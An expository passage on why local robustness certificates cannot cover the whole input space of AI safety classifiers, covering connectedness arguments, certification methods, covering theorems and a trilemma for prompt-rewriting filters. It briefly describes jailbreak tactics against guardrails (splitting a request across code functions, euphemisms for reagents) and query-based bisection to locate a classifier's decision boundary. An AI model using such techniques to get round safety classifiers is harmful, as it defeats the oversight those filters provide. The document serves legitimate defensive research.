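# Limits of local robustness certification for AI classifiers over whole input spaces

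## What a robustness certificate guarantees, and for which inputs

A classifier is a function that gives each input one label from a fixed list. A spam filter, for example, has two labels, and an image classifier may have a thousand. Since about 2013 researchers have known that a small, deliberate change to an image, often too small for a person to see, can make a neural network change its label. Developers proposed many defences, but better attacks later broke many of them. A robustness certificate, which is meant to end this cycle, is a proof that the classifier gives the same label to every input within a stated distance of one given input. It rules out every attack within that distance, including those nobody has thought of yet.

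Each such proof is local, which means it covers only one input and the inputs near it. A separate question is whether many local proofs can add up to a guarantee over every input a classifier might receive. This question has become practical because AI companies now use classifiers to screen the inputs and outputs of their language models.

A safety classifier, or guardrail classifier, labels inputs or outputs as harmful or acceptable so that a system can block the harmful ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a pair of them, one that reads the user's prompt and another that reads the model's answer as it is generated. In the successor system, described in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a probe that uses little compute reads the language model's activations (the numbers the network computes on its way to an answer) and passes suspicious exchanges to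 a stronger classifier, which evaluates the prompt and answer together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) reports that this system has a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. In the last step of many safety classifiers, the network computes a score, and the system treats the input as harmful if the score exceeds a threshold.

### Inputs and distances

The input space of a classifier is the set of all inputs it could receive, whether or not they resemble its training data. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, an input is a list of 150,528 numbers, and the space includes random static as well as photographs. For text, an input is a sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 prompts of exactly twenty tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. For a probe, an input is a vector of activations,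 or embedding, that a network uses to represent a text internally.

A guarantee "within a stated distance" depends on how distance is measured. For lists of numbers, the two usual measures are ℓ2 distance, which is ordinary straight-line distance, and ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change in any single number. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), an ℓ2 change of 1.0 is enough to alter one pixel by the full 255 brightness steps, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each.

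The choice of norm matters a good deal. Under a conversion rule given in *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), an ℓ2 certificate of radius 0.5 on a 224-by-224 colour image protects against changing every colour value at once by only about 0.0013 on a scale from 0 to 1, or a third of one brightness step. An attacker can therefore leave the protected set by making a very small change to every value.

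The natural distance between two texts is the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. This distance is mathematically valid but tracks meaning badly, since inserting a single "not" can reverse a sentence while a full paraphrase preserves its meaning. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, regard defining a workable and meaningful neighbourhood in token space as an open problem. They therefore move their proofs to the activations just before a classifier's final layer, where texts with similar meanings tend to lie close together. But they cannot turn a point in that space back into a prompt, so when they find a failure there, they do not have the text that would trigger it.

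### Local robustness, and the proof of it

A classifier F is locally robust at an input x, with radius ε, if F(x′) = F(x) for every input x′ whose distance from x is at most ε. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) state this definition in *Lipschitz Thinking* for any space with a distance, so it applies to pixels, edits and activations.

A toy case shows how it behaves. Let the input be a single number x between 0 and 1, and let a safety classifier label x harmful when x is at least 0.5 and acceptable otherwise. The decision boundary is the set of points that have differently labelled inputs arbitrarily close to them; here it is the single point 0.5. At x = 0.2 the classifier is locally robust at every radius below 0.3. At x = 0.45 it is robust only at radii below 0.05, and at 0.5 itself no positive radius works. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, remark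 that local robustness cannot hold at every point unless the model is degenerate. (Token space needs a small amendment. Two different prompts are always at least one edit apart, so nothing is arbitrarily close to anything else, and what matters there is pairs of neighbouring prompts with different labels.)

The distance to the boundary is easy to find in the toy case and for any linear classifier, including a linear probe. If the classifier labels x by the sign of w·x + b, the ℓ2 distance from x to the boundary is |w·x + b| divided by the length of w. Deep networks have no such formula, so a method has to establish some safe distance by other means. A certificate is a proof, exact or with a stated error probability, that local robustness holds at a given input. The certified radius is the distance up to which the proof holds, and the certified region is the set of inputs the proof covers,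 usually a ball around the certified input.

Three families of methods produce most of the certificates in the literature.

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to each of many copies of the input, runs an existing classifier on them and returns the majority label. The certified radius is how far the input can move before the majority label could change, and it grows as the vote becomes more lopsided. The certificate applies to the majority-vote classifier, not the original one. Because the vote is only a sample, the certificate has some probability of being wrong, which was at most 0.1% in most of the experiments by Cohen and colleagues.

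Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) developed interval bound propagation (IBP) into a training method in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. IBP starts with a lower and an upper limit on every number in the input, then calculates the resulting limits layer by layer through the network. If the lower limit on the predicted label's score is above the upper limit on every other label's score, every input within the input limits gets that label.

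Lipschitz methods use a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much a function's output can change per unit change of its input. If the top label's score is well above the runner-up's and the constant is small, no change to the input within a certain distance can alter the predicted label. Once the constant is known, computing the certificate takes a single run of the network.

As practitioners use them on large networks, these methods are sound but incomplete. A certificate means the label is stable (for smoothing, up to the error probability), but the label may also be stable where the method fails to issue one. Complete methods either prove robustness or find a counterexample, but the problem they solve is NP-complete for standard networks, and the computation required becomes impractical as networks grow.

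The toy classifier's score, x − 0.5, changes by exactly 1 per unit of x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. If an incomplete Lipschitz method can only prove that the constant is at most 2, it will certify half the true distance to the decision boundary at every input.

| Input | Label | True distance to the boundary | Robust at radius 0.1? | Radius from the loose bound | Certified at radius 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
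| 0.20 | acceptable | 0.30 | yes | 0.15 | yes |
| 0.45 | acceptable | 0.05 | no | 0.025 | no |
| 0.65 | harmful | 0.15 | yes | 0.075 | no |
| 0.90 | harmful | 0.40 | yes | 0.20 | yes |

The gap is the set of inputs that have no certificate at the stated radius. In this example, at radius 0.1, the gap runs from 0.4 to 0.6 with perfect proofs and from 0.3 to 0.7 with the loose bound. Better proofs could certify the outer parts of the wider gap, where inputs such as 0.65 are robust but not proven to be. No proof could certify the inputs between 0.4 and 0.6, because they are not robust at that radius.

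Coverage, the share of inputs that carry a certificate, depends on how one measures it. Measured by length, coverage here is 80% with perfect proofs and 60% with the loose bound. If all everyday inputs fall below 0.2 or above 0.8, coverage under their distribution is 100% in both cases, although the gap is as wide as before.

### Certificates computed beforehand and certificates computed on demand

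There are two ways to use a certification method, and they support very different claims.

One way to use a certification method is to run it beforehand on a finite list of test inputs, as most published results do. Cohen and colleagues certified the CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 small images and a sample of 500 images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. On ImageNet, their best classifier at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 was both correct and certifiably robust on 49% of the sample. These proofs cover only those 500 images and the balls around them, so they don't apply to a new photograph unless it lies inside one of the balls.

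An input inside a neighbour's certified region is guaranteed the same label, but not the same radius. Suppose the toy classifier has a certificate of radius 0.1 at x = 0.35. The input 0.44 lies in the certified region, so it gets the same label as 0.35. But it is only 0.06 from the boundary, so a perturbation of 0.1 can change its label.

The other way is to run the method on each input as it arrives. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) treats this as the standard use. If the certificate succeeds, the system uses the label, and otherwise it abstains. Leino and colleagues build the check into the network itself, with an extra refusal output, written ⊥, for inputs that fail it. For any input in the whole space, including one nobody foresaw, the label is stable within ε if the check succeeds. This doesn't guarantee how often the check succeeds,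 which a test set can estimate only for inputs that resemble it.

On-demand use also changes the certificate's purpose, because the system sees only the input that arrives, which an attacker may already have altered. If the attacker moved the original by at most ε, then the original lies within ε of the arriving input, and a certificate of radius ε there shows that the classifier gives both the same label. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that the direction of edits matters. If an attacker can insert tokens, the certificate must cover deletions, because deleting the inserted tokens restores the original.

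The amount of computation certification requires determines which systems can use it. Zargarbashi and colleagues treat 2,000 model runs per input as typical for smoothing. Cohen and colleagues used about 100,000, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet image on the hardware of the time. Lipschitz certificates require far less computation per input because most of the work is done only once. For example, the certifier in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) computes the bounds in advance, then compares each output with them.

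Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the computation smoothing needs by accepting a weaker guarantee than a certificate as defined above. In their ImageNet test, a substitute check replaced 1,950 of the model runs with one. It approved 56% of images, while full smoothing certified 70%. The check limits wrongful approvals only on average, here to 5% of inputs. This limit is useful for describing traffic as a whole, but it guarantees nothing about any particular input. It holds if the original inputs come from the same source as the data used to calibrate the check. It allows for small tampering with such inputs, but does not cover unusual inputs that someone composes on purpose.

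On-demand checking also lets an attacker target the checking program. The theorem behind the software that Leino and colleagues released was sound, but Tobler and colleagues found bugs in the code. The program certified any output whose scores were all equal, so an attacker who knew the network's weights could search for an input that produced such an output and have it certified at any radius. A second bug affected the Lipschitz constants. By exploiting it, Tobler and colleagues got the program to report 98.42% of 10,000 handwritten digits as correctly labelled and robust at a radius of 1.58, then found label-changing perturbations of that size for 8,682 of the digits it had certified. Machine-checked proofs about the code of their own certifier rule out these errors.

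### Three things "covering the input space" could mean

Someone who says that certificates cover the input space might mean that every input is robust, that every input is either robust or refused, or that every input is correctly labelled. People easily confuse these three claims, and only the last is what the operator of a safety classifier ultimately wants.

Local robustness does not require correct labels. A classifier that labels every input acceptable is locally robust at every input and every radius, because its label never changes. Its coverage is 100% under any measure, but it lets every harmful prompt through. Cullen and colleagues make the same point with a classifier that returns one class everywhere, which is certified at every point but has low accuracy. Gowal and colleagues use the constant classifier as a minimal baseline. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, its verified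 error rate would be 99.9%, all of it from wrong labels rather than instability.

Correctness does not imply robustness either. If true harm in the toy example begins at exactly 0.5, the threshold classifier is right about every input, but it is still not robust at 0.45.

The toy classifier can meet the "robust or refused" requirement by returning ⊥ between 0.4 and 0.6, which makes every label it does return stable within 0.1. Leino and colleagues note that a model could meet such a requirement trivially by returning ⊥ for every input, so the guarantee is of little use without a refusal rate. The guarantee also does not ensure that labels are correct. If true harm begins at 0.3, every input from 0.3 up to 0.4 is harmful, but the classifier labels it acceptable with a valid certificate.

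A certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, but a wrong prediction can be stable too. Brau and colleagues observe that a system would need access to the true answer while it runs to certify correctness, and that no current approach comes close. Researchers can report certified accuracy on a test set, meaning the share of inputs that are both correctly classified and certified, because people have already supplied the true labels, but new inputs arrive without them.

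### An attacker who chooses the input

For a classifier that sorts holiday photographs, a gap that ordinary inputs rarely enter is a small problem, because if one photograph in ten thousand falls into it, only about one in ten thousand is at risk. A safety classifier can't rely on the gap being rare, because the people it is meant to stop choose their own inputs, can try many, and keep whichever one works. Cullen and colleagues note that an attacker needs only one working example, while the defender ideally has to stop them all. Against the toy classifier, an attacker would try inputs between 0.4 and 0.6, however rarely anyone else sends them. An input in the gap may still get the right label, but nobody has proved that small changes to the input won't change that label.

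An attacker also doesn't have to stay close to a certified input. A certificate around a plainly worded harmful request covers small changes to that request. Anthropic describes attackers who scattered a request across the functions of a codebase and told the model to reassemble it, and others who had the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings". These inputs are many edits away from the plain wording, so the certificate does not cover them, and stopping them depends on whether the classifier labels them correctly.

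Developers currently answer this threat mostly by testing. Anthropic's testers spent over 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts against its newer system and found one high-risk vulnerability, a strong result for a deployed defence. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* records universal jailbreaks, techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system the institute had tested. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that it found none for two of four leading models, but added that this did not certify them as safe. Kezins and colleagues explain that such tests show only that the attacks tried did not work, not that every possible attack would fail. A proof over the whole input space would cover the untried attacks too, and the obvious way to attempt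 one is to certify so many inputs that the regions around them leave no gaps.

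## Why certified regions cannot fill a connected input space

A finite number of certified regions cannot cover the whole space of images if the classifier uses both of its labels. Each region has a single label, so two regions that share a point must have the same label. If the regions covered the space, which is connected, one could travel from any region to any other through regions that share points, and the label would never change. The classifier would then give every image the same label, which would make it useless as a filter.

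### The connectedness lemma

A more careful version of this argument works for any number of regions. It relies on the input space being connected, which means that the space cannot be split into two non-empty parts so that every point has a ball around it lying wholly in its own part. The space of images is connected because one can gradually blend any image into any other without leaving the space. A space of activation vectors is also connected if it includes every list of real numbers.

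If every point of a connected space has a ball of positive radius around it on which the classifier gives one label, then the classifier gives the same label to every point. This lemma holds even if the radius differs from point to point and is arbitrarily small.

1. Suppose instead that the classifier uses both labels. Let H be the set of inputs it labels harmful and A the set it labels acceptable. Neither set is empty, they do not overlap, and together they make up the whole space.
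2. Take any point of H. By assumption it has a ball around it with a constant label, so that ball lies wholly in H. In the same way, every point of A has a ball lying wholly in A.
3. H and A now split the space in exactly the way that connectedness rules out, so the classifier cannot use both labels.

Any classifier with two labels on a connected space therefore has at least one input with no positive certified radius. The same proof works for more than two labels if A is the set of all inputs not labelled harmful. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) proves the lemma in terms of continuity, showing that a classifier whose inputs are lists of numbers between fixed limits is continuous only if it is constant. Brau and colleagues conclude that no classifier with two labels is Lipschitz in the strict sense. The label has to jump from one value to the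 other even if the classifier's score changes gradually.

A bisection search can also find such an input. It starts with one input the classifier labels harmful and one it labels acceptable, gets the label of the midpoint, keeps the half of the line whose ends have different labels, and repeats. After 30 rounds, the remaining piece is about a billionth of the original length. The pieces shrink towards a single point, and every ball around that point contains inputs with both labels. The search uses only labels, so anyone who can query a classifier at chosen points can get very close to its decision boundary. They won't necessarily find a harmful input that the classifier passes, since the labels on both sides of the boundary may be correct.

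Taken alone, the lemma leaves very little uncovered. The toy classifier, with its boundary at 0.5, is robust even at 0.4999, for any radius below 0.0001. If the radius may shrink in this way, only the boundary itself has to go without certificates, and in typical applications the boundary has zero volume, as *A Domain-Theoretic Framework* points out. (An infinite family of regions can even include the boundary. In the toy example the region of radius 0.25 around 0.75 reaches down to exactly 0.5, and an endless series of smaller regions can fill everything below. But 0.5 then sits on the rim of its region, right next to acceptable inputs, and still has no certificate of its own.)

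### The gap at a fixed radius

Shrinking radii are of little use to an operator who wants protection against attacks of a given size. If the radius is fixed at ε, the gap includes every input closer than ε to the boundary. If an input x is closer than ε to a boundary point b, then at least one input within ε of x has a different label from x, because inputs with different labels lie arbitrarily close to b. No proof can certify x at radius ε, because x is not robust at that radius.

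Leino and colleagues also prove that if a classifier is robust at radius ε at two inputs and gives them different labels, the inputs are more than 2ε apart. Otherwise their midpoint would lie within ε of both and would need both labels. A gap at least 2ε wide therefore separates the certified harmful inputs from the certified acceptable ones, and any continuous path between the two sets covers at least that distance inside the gap. The share of the space that the gap takes up depends on the shape of the boundary and the number of dimensions.

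This restriction is mild for ordinary photographs. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, two 224-by-224 photographs are far enough apart if every colour value differs by about 0.0026. The restriction matters for inputs deliberately placed between regions with different labels.

### Prompts that differ by one edit

Text needs a separate argument because a ball of radius one half around a prompt contains only that prompt. Every classifier therefore meets the lemma's condition trivially, so meeting it implies nothing about the classifier.

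In the discrete version, the input space is a graph in which each prompt is a vertex and an edge joins any two prompts that are one edit apart. A path connects any two prompts, since one can delete the first and type in the second, one edit at a time. If the classifier labels one prompt harmful and another acceptable, the label must change at some step along any path between them. The two prompts at that step are one edit apart and have different labels, so neither can have a certificate of radius 1.

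Suppose a classifier flags a request of twenty tokens and passes the empty prompt. Deleting the tokens one at a time must change the label at some step, and a binary search finds such a step in about five queries. The prompt just after that step may be useless to an attacker, because it may have lost the words that made the request harmful.

The separation result also holds for prompts. If two prompts have different labels and each has a certificate of radius r, where r is a whole number, they are at least 2r + 1 edits apart.

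The path argument guarantees one such edge, but there can be far more. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) studies strings of bits, where distance is the number of bits that differ. One of its examples is parity, which labels a string by whether it has an odd number of ones. Flipping any bit changes the label, so no input has a certificate of radius 1 and the gap is the entire space. The same is true of a classifier that copies one bit of its input, since flipping that bit always changes the label. Similarly, if a keyword filter blocks every prompt that contains a certain word, no acceptable prompt has a certificate of radius 1, because inserting the word gets it blocked.

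### Whether certification is futile

In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) use an argument about the line between two differently labelled inputs to prove three propositions about classifiers that take real-valued inputs and use at least two labels. No such classifier is robust at every input, whatever the value of ε (Proposition 2). Each has some input at which it is not robust for any ε (Proposition 3). Nobody can certify the robustness of such a classifier (Proposition 4). Izza and Marques-Silva extend these results to discrete inputs, provided ε is at least the smallest possible change. They conclude that efforts at certification are "necessarily futile" and that ongoing work on local robustness is "misguided".

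Izza and Marques-Silva give an example with one numerical input and five training points. A classifier trained with a standard software package outputs 1 when 0.93198992x − 0.64735516 is at least zero, which puts the threshold at x = 0.69459. It classifies all five training points correctly and is robust at each of them for any ε below 0.0054, the distance from the threshold to the nearest training point, 0.7. Someone who tested only the training points would call the classifier certified at that radius. Izza and Marques-Silva call that conclusion an error because the classifier is not robust at x = 0.69459 for any ε.

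The propositions about robustness are correct. Whether the one about certification is correct depends on what a certificate is meant to guarantee. Izza and Marques-Silva take their definition from Cohen and colleagues, who called a classifier certifiably robust if one can easily obtain, for any input, a guarantee that the prediction is constant in some set around it. If this definition is read literally, no classifier with two labels can meet it on a connected space, because the prediction is not constant around points on the decision boundary. Brau and colleagues have the same problem in their 2026 tutorial, where they require a program that returns a non-zero radius at every input.

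What certification programs compute is more modest. For ℓ2 distance, the formula that Brau and colleagues give for the certified radius is

(top score − runner-up score) / (√2 · L),

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the function that computes the scores. The radius varies from input to input. When the two scores tie, it is zero, and a radius of zero claims nothing. So the formula never contradicts the lemma, even if the definition does.

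Published results report the percentage of inputs certified at a given radius, not a single radius that holds everywhere. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) defines a network's robustness over a dataset as the number of certifiably robust inputs divided by the number of inputs. A figure like 49% of test images at radius 0.5 can therefore be true even though a point at the boundary cannot be certified.

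The five-point example itself shows why such figures are worth having. The gap between the two classes in the training data runs from 0.4 to 0.7, and the learned threshold lies almost at its upper end. Compare it with a threshold in the middle, at 0.55:

| Training input | Label | Distance to the learned threshold, 0.6946 | Distance to a threshold at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0 | 0.6946 | 0.55 |
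| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3946 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.2946 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.0054 | 0.15 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.3054 | 0.45 |

The classifier with the middle threshold is robust at all five training points for any radius below 0.15, about 28 times the limit for the learned threshold, which fails at one of the five points at a radius of 0.1. Accuracy doesn't show this difference, because both classifiers get every training point right. They are also equally bad by the standard of Izza and Marques-Silva, because both have a point with no certificate. Certification at the training points does show the difference, so calling certification "futile" is too strong.

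Izza and Marques-Silva make a stronger argument about input distributions. They anticipate the objection that real inputs follow a distribution in which boundary points rarely occur. They answer that a distribution makes some inputs unlikely without excluding them, and that people have to estimate it from a negligible fraction of the space. This is a serious problem for a safety classifier, because attackers choose their own inputs. It is also a reason not to call a classifier "certified" without naming the inputs and the radius.

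They also took 13 binarized neural networks, which are simplified so that a logic solver can reason about them exactly, and had a solver search each one for any two inputs that differ in one value and get different classes. The solver found a pair for every network, taking between a quarter of a second and about two and a half minutes on a laptop. The path argument already shows that such pairs exist, so the useful finding is how quickly a solver can produce them when it may use any input, including ones that don't look like anything recognizable.

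### Ways out

The lemma has two premises: the space is connected, and the label has to be constant around every point. One can give up either.

The input space is not connected if only some inputs are valid and the valid ones form well-separated groups. Gourdeau and colleagues describe this condition using balls around the valid inputs. If all the balls merge into one connected region, only a constant labelling can be robust at every valid input. A classifier can separate harmful inputs from acceptable ones and still be robust at every valid input if the balls around the two groups do not overlap, because its boundary can lie in the space between them.

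Image datasets seem to have this separation. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label. In the datasets it covers, the smallest distance was three to seven times the attack radius that researchers usually test. On SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, the smallest distance was 0.094 and the attack radius was 0.031, after three faulty examples out of 73,257 were removed. These distances exceed the required 2ε, so a robust classifier for those images exists, though training may not find it.

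Classes in tabular data are less cleanly separated. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) covers 13 datasets, eight of which were already separated. The other five contained nearly identical examples with different labels, and separating the worst of them would require removing 32% of its examples. The standard for separation was also very lenient, with a radius of only 0.00001.

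Separation can also undo impossibility results based on probability. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) discusses a theorem by Shafahi and colleagues that gives a lower bound on the probability that a random input is either misclassified or open to attack. The bound depends on how concentrated the data are. If most of the data lie in a few small regions, the bound falls below zero and no longer rules anything out.

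I would not expect prompts to satisfy the condition under edit distance, and the reason is easy to see.

"How do I kill weeds?" and "How do I kill people?" are both valid prompts that differ by one token but need different labels. Attackers can also send invalid prompts.

Narrowing the set of allowed changes can also disconnect the input space. If the certificate only has to cover switching letters between upper and lower case, each prompt connects only to versions of itself with different capitalization. A classifier that converts every prompt to lower case before classifying it is then robust at every input and can still use both labels, but the guarantee covers only changes in case.

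The other premise is that labels must stay constant around every point. This is the wrong requirement where a harmless request borders on a harmful one. Gourdeau and colleagues compare two standards for judging a classifier under attack. Under "constant in the ball", the classifier fails at x if some input near x gets a label different from the true label of x. Under "exact in the ball", it fails only if some input near x gets a label that is wrong for that input. A perfect classifier can fail the constant standard but never the exact one, because its boundary lies exactly where the true classes meet.

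The exact standard is closer to what the operator of a safety classifier wants, but it is much harder to check because it requires the true labels of inputs outside the training data. It is also hard to learn. Gourdeau and colleagues give an example in which the true label is either the first bit of the input or the second, and the two bits agree in all the training data. No amount of such data shows which bit determines the label. If an attacker flips one of the two bits, the two possible rules disagree, and any answer the classifier gives is wrong under one of them. Under at least one rule, the classifier is therefore open to attack on at least half of all inputs. A safety classifier could face the same difficulty if, for example, harmful requests in its training data always had a hostile tone.

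Sometimes the boundary between two labels has no single correct location. In *Relaxing Local Robustness*, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) give the example of an image that shows two subjects, where either label is acceptable. Their method lets the designer specify which labels a margin must separate and which may be adjacent. A safety classifier with the labels "harmless", "borderline" and "seriously harmful" could require a margin only between the two extremes.

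The remaining option is to refuse to classify inputs near the boundary. A guarantee over a whole connected space requires this or something similar. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework* proves that any robust approximation of a classifier with two labels must return more than one label at some input. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) gets a similar effect by requiring nearby inputs to receive the same label only when the classifier is confident about both.

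### Classifiers with many categories

When a classifier has many labels, small changes to one input might lead to any of a large number of them, not just the two that occur near a boundary point in the two-label case. A classical theorem gives conditions under which this must happen. Its equivalent versions are named after the mathematicians who proved them: Sperner, Lebesgue, and Knaster, Kuratowski and Mazurkiewicz (KKM).

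The d-dimensional unit cube is the set of all lists of d numbers between 0 and 1. Two of its faces are opposite if some coordinate is 0 on one and 1 on the other. If every point of the cube has one of finitely many colours, and no colour appears on two opposite faces, then some point touches at least d + 1 colours. This means that every ball around that point, however small, contains all of those colours.

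For d = 1, the cube is a line whose two ends have different colours, and the theorem reduces to the toy classifier, where two colours must meet somewhere. For d = 2, the cube is a square, divided like a map into countries, none of which reaches from one side to the opposite side. At least three countries must then meet at some point. In a chessboard pattern, four squares meet at each corner. Shifting alternate rows, as in a brick wall, reduces that to three, the minimum.

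Vander Woude, Dixon and colleagues (2023), in *Neighborhood Variants of the KKM Lemma, Lebesgue Covering Theorem, and Sperner's Lemma*, replace the single point with a small ball. Under the same condition on opposite faces, some ℓ∞ ball of radius ε contains at least

(1 + ε/(1 + ε))^d

colours. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1 this comes to about 6,000, compared with 101 from the classical theorem. The proof is a volume argument:

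1. Enlarge the cube by ε on every side, and colour the new rim by copying the nearest colour of the original cube.
2. No colour reaches two opposite faces, so in each coordinate every colour stays clear of one side. One can therefore thicken each colour by ε towards a suitable corner without leaving the enlarged cube.
3. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a standard bound on the volume of thickened sets, this multiplies the volume of each colour by at least the factor above.
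4. The thickened colours now have a total volume of at least that factor times the volume of the enlarged cube, but they all fit inside it. Some point must lie in at least that many of them, and it is within ε of every one of those colours.
5. If the point lies in the rim, moving it to the nearest point of the original cube preserves the result.

Storing the inputs with limited precision changes the result little. Vander Woude and colleagues also prove a version for grids, which subtracts the largest distance from a point to its nearest grid point from ε. With 256 brightness levels per number, the figure of 6,000 falls to about 5,200.

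A two-label classifier does not meet the hypothesis of these theorems. They require all 2^d corners of the cube to have different labels, because any two corners lie on opposite faces. For d = 100, that means about 10^30 labels. An image classifier with a thousand labels could meet the condition only if each input had at most nine numbers. The covering theorems therefore add nothing to the connectedness lemma for a guardrail that labels inputs "harmful" or "acceptable", and they are not evidence that such a guardrail is unusually fragile in high dimensions.

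A panel of detectors can meet the theorem's hypothesis if each combination of answers counts as a category. Suppose 100 yes-or-no detectors all read the same 100 numbers, and each detector always answers "no" when its own number is at the minimum and "yes" when it is at the maximum. Then, at some input, changes of at most 0.1 per number can produce at least 6,000 different combinations of answers. If the system then reduces each combination to "block" or "allow", the theorem does not apply to that final decision because it has only two labels.

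### Cutting the domain into small cells

The theorems matter more for a common verification strategy, which is to cut the input domain into small cells and prove that the label is constant on each. In this case the cells serve as the colours. Small cells cannot span the domain, so the theorems apply even if the classifier has only two labels.

*Geometry of Rounding* (Vander Woude, Dixon and colleagues, 2023) proves that if no cell has a diameter above D, some ball of radius ε meets at least (1 + 2ε/D)^d cells. *The Geometry of Rounding* (Vander Woude, Dixon and colleagues, 2022) proves that when cells have bounded size, some ball of any given radius always meets at least d + 1 of them. It also describes an arrangement of cubes in which very small balls never meet more than d + 1. The size limit is essential because cells shaped like the layers of an onion, which grow outward without limit,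 meet only two at a time.

The table below gives results for d = 100 and cubes of side 1. Its last column shows the largest number of cells that any ball meets in the arrangements that Vander Woude and colleagues construct.

| Radius ε of the ball | Cells that some ball must meet, in any arrangement | Most cells that any ball meets, in a known arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 101 | 101 |
| 0.05 | about 14,000 | about 26 billion |
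| 0.1 | about 83 million | about 3.7 × 10^15 |
| 0.5 | about 1.3 × 10^30 | about 1.3 × 10^30 |

Suppose a verifier has proved a label for each cell, and an operator wants to combine those proofs into a certificate of radius 0.1 at a particular input. Every cell that the ball around the input touches must have the same label. At the worst inputs, the ball touches at least 83 million cells, however the cells are arranged. The operator then has many labels to check, but certification is still possible because they may well all match. A method that certifies the ball directly avoids these checks.

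A cell that the decision boundary passes through contains both labels, so no verifier can prove a single label for it. Smaller cells make the band of mixed cells thinner, but some mixed cells always remain. In 100 dimensions, halving the side of cubic cells also multiplies the total number of cells by about 10^30.

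## What continuity implies for filters that rewrite prompts

Some defences change a suspicious prompt instead of blocking it. A paraphrasing filter, for example, rewords each prompt before the language model reads it, to try to break any attack it contains. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a filter cannot make every prompt safe if it is continuous, meaning that similar prompts get similar rewrites, and leaves safe prompts unchanged. The paper focuses on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads, but the proof applies to any kind of harmful prompt.

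### The trilemma and its proof

Let X be the space of prompts, which must be connected. The harm score f is a continuous function that measures how far the model's response to each prompt departs from the desired behaviour. A prompt x is safe if f(x) is below a threshold τ and unsafe if f(x) is above it. The filter is a map D from X to itself, and the model receives D(x) instead of x.

An ideal filter would have three properties:

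- Continuity: D is a continuous map.
- Utility preservation: D(x) = x for every safe x.
- Completeness: f(D(x)) < τ for every x.

If X contains at least one safe and one unsafe prompt, no filter has all three.

1. The fixed points of D, the prompts with D(x) = x, form a closed set. If fixed points approach a limit, continuity makes the limit a fixed point too.
2. Every safe prompt is a fixed point, so every limit of safe prompts is also one.
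3. The safe region is open, because a small enough change to a safe prompt keeps its score below τ. In a connected space only the empty set and the whole space are both open and closed, so the safe region is not closed.
4. Some limit z of safe prompts therefore lies outside the safe region. Its score is not below τ, and a limit of scores below τ cannot exceed τ, so f(z) = τ.
5. By step 2, D(z) = z. Hence f(D(z)) = τ, and D is not complete.

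The proof uses connectedness much as the lemma about classifiers does. Bhatt and colleagues also show that each condition is necessary. In the earlier toy example, with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5, a filter that sends everything from 0.5 upwards to 0 is complete and preserves utility, but is discontinuous at 0.5. A filter that replaces every prompt with one fixed safe prompt is continuous and complete, but does not preserve utility. If the space has only two separate points, one safe and one unsafe, a filter that sends the unsafe point to the safe one has all three properties.

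### How serious the guaranteed failure is

The theorem guarantees only that some prompt scores exactly τ after filtering. In the toy example, the filter D(x) = min(x, 0.5) is continuous, leaves safe prompts unchanged and never produces a score above 0.5. It is incomplete only because a score of exactly 0.5 counts as a failure. If real harm starts at 0.6, this filter stops all of it, but also rewrites some harmless prompts between 0.5 and 0.6. Bhatt and colleagues accept this point and recommend setting τ so that the model's behaviour at the threshold is benign, such as a polite refusal.

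The result also depends on how strictly the filter must preserve utility. It still holds if D may reword safe prompts but must keep their scores the same. If D may change those scores by up to ε, Bhatt and colleagues prove that some prompt at the threshold still ends up with a score of at least τ − ε. They say the impossibility survives, but a score of τ − ε is below the threshold and therefore safe. The continuous filter D(x) = 0.98 · min(x, 0.5) changes safe scores by less than 0.01 and never produces a score above 0.49, so it is complete.

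The failure is worse if safe prompts surround the harmful ones. Suppose that only the numbers between 0.4 and 0.6 are harmful. A continuous filter that leaves safe prompts unchanged must also leave 0.4 and 0.6 unchanged. Because it is continuous, it must also output every value between them, so every harmful prompt, including the worst, is still the filter's output for some input. The same happens in any number of dimensions when a ball of harmful prompts has safe prompts on all sides, because no continuous map can send a ball onto its surface while leaving every point of the surface in place. Lowering τ doesn't help. Whether safe prompts surround harmful ones in this way depends on how one maps text into a continuous space.

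### The two stronger results

Two further theorems describe what happens near the fixed prompt z. They assume that X has a distance, and that f and D have Lipschitz constants L and K. The first is a bound:

f(D(x)) ≥ τ − L · K · dist(x, z).

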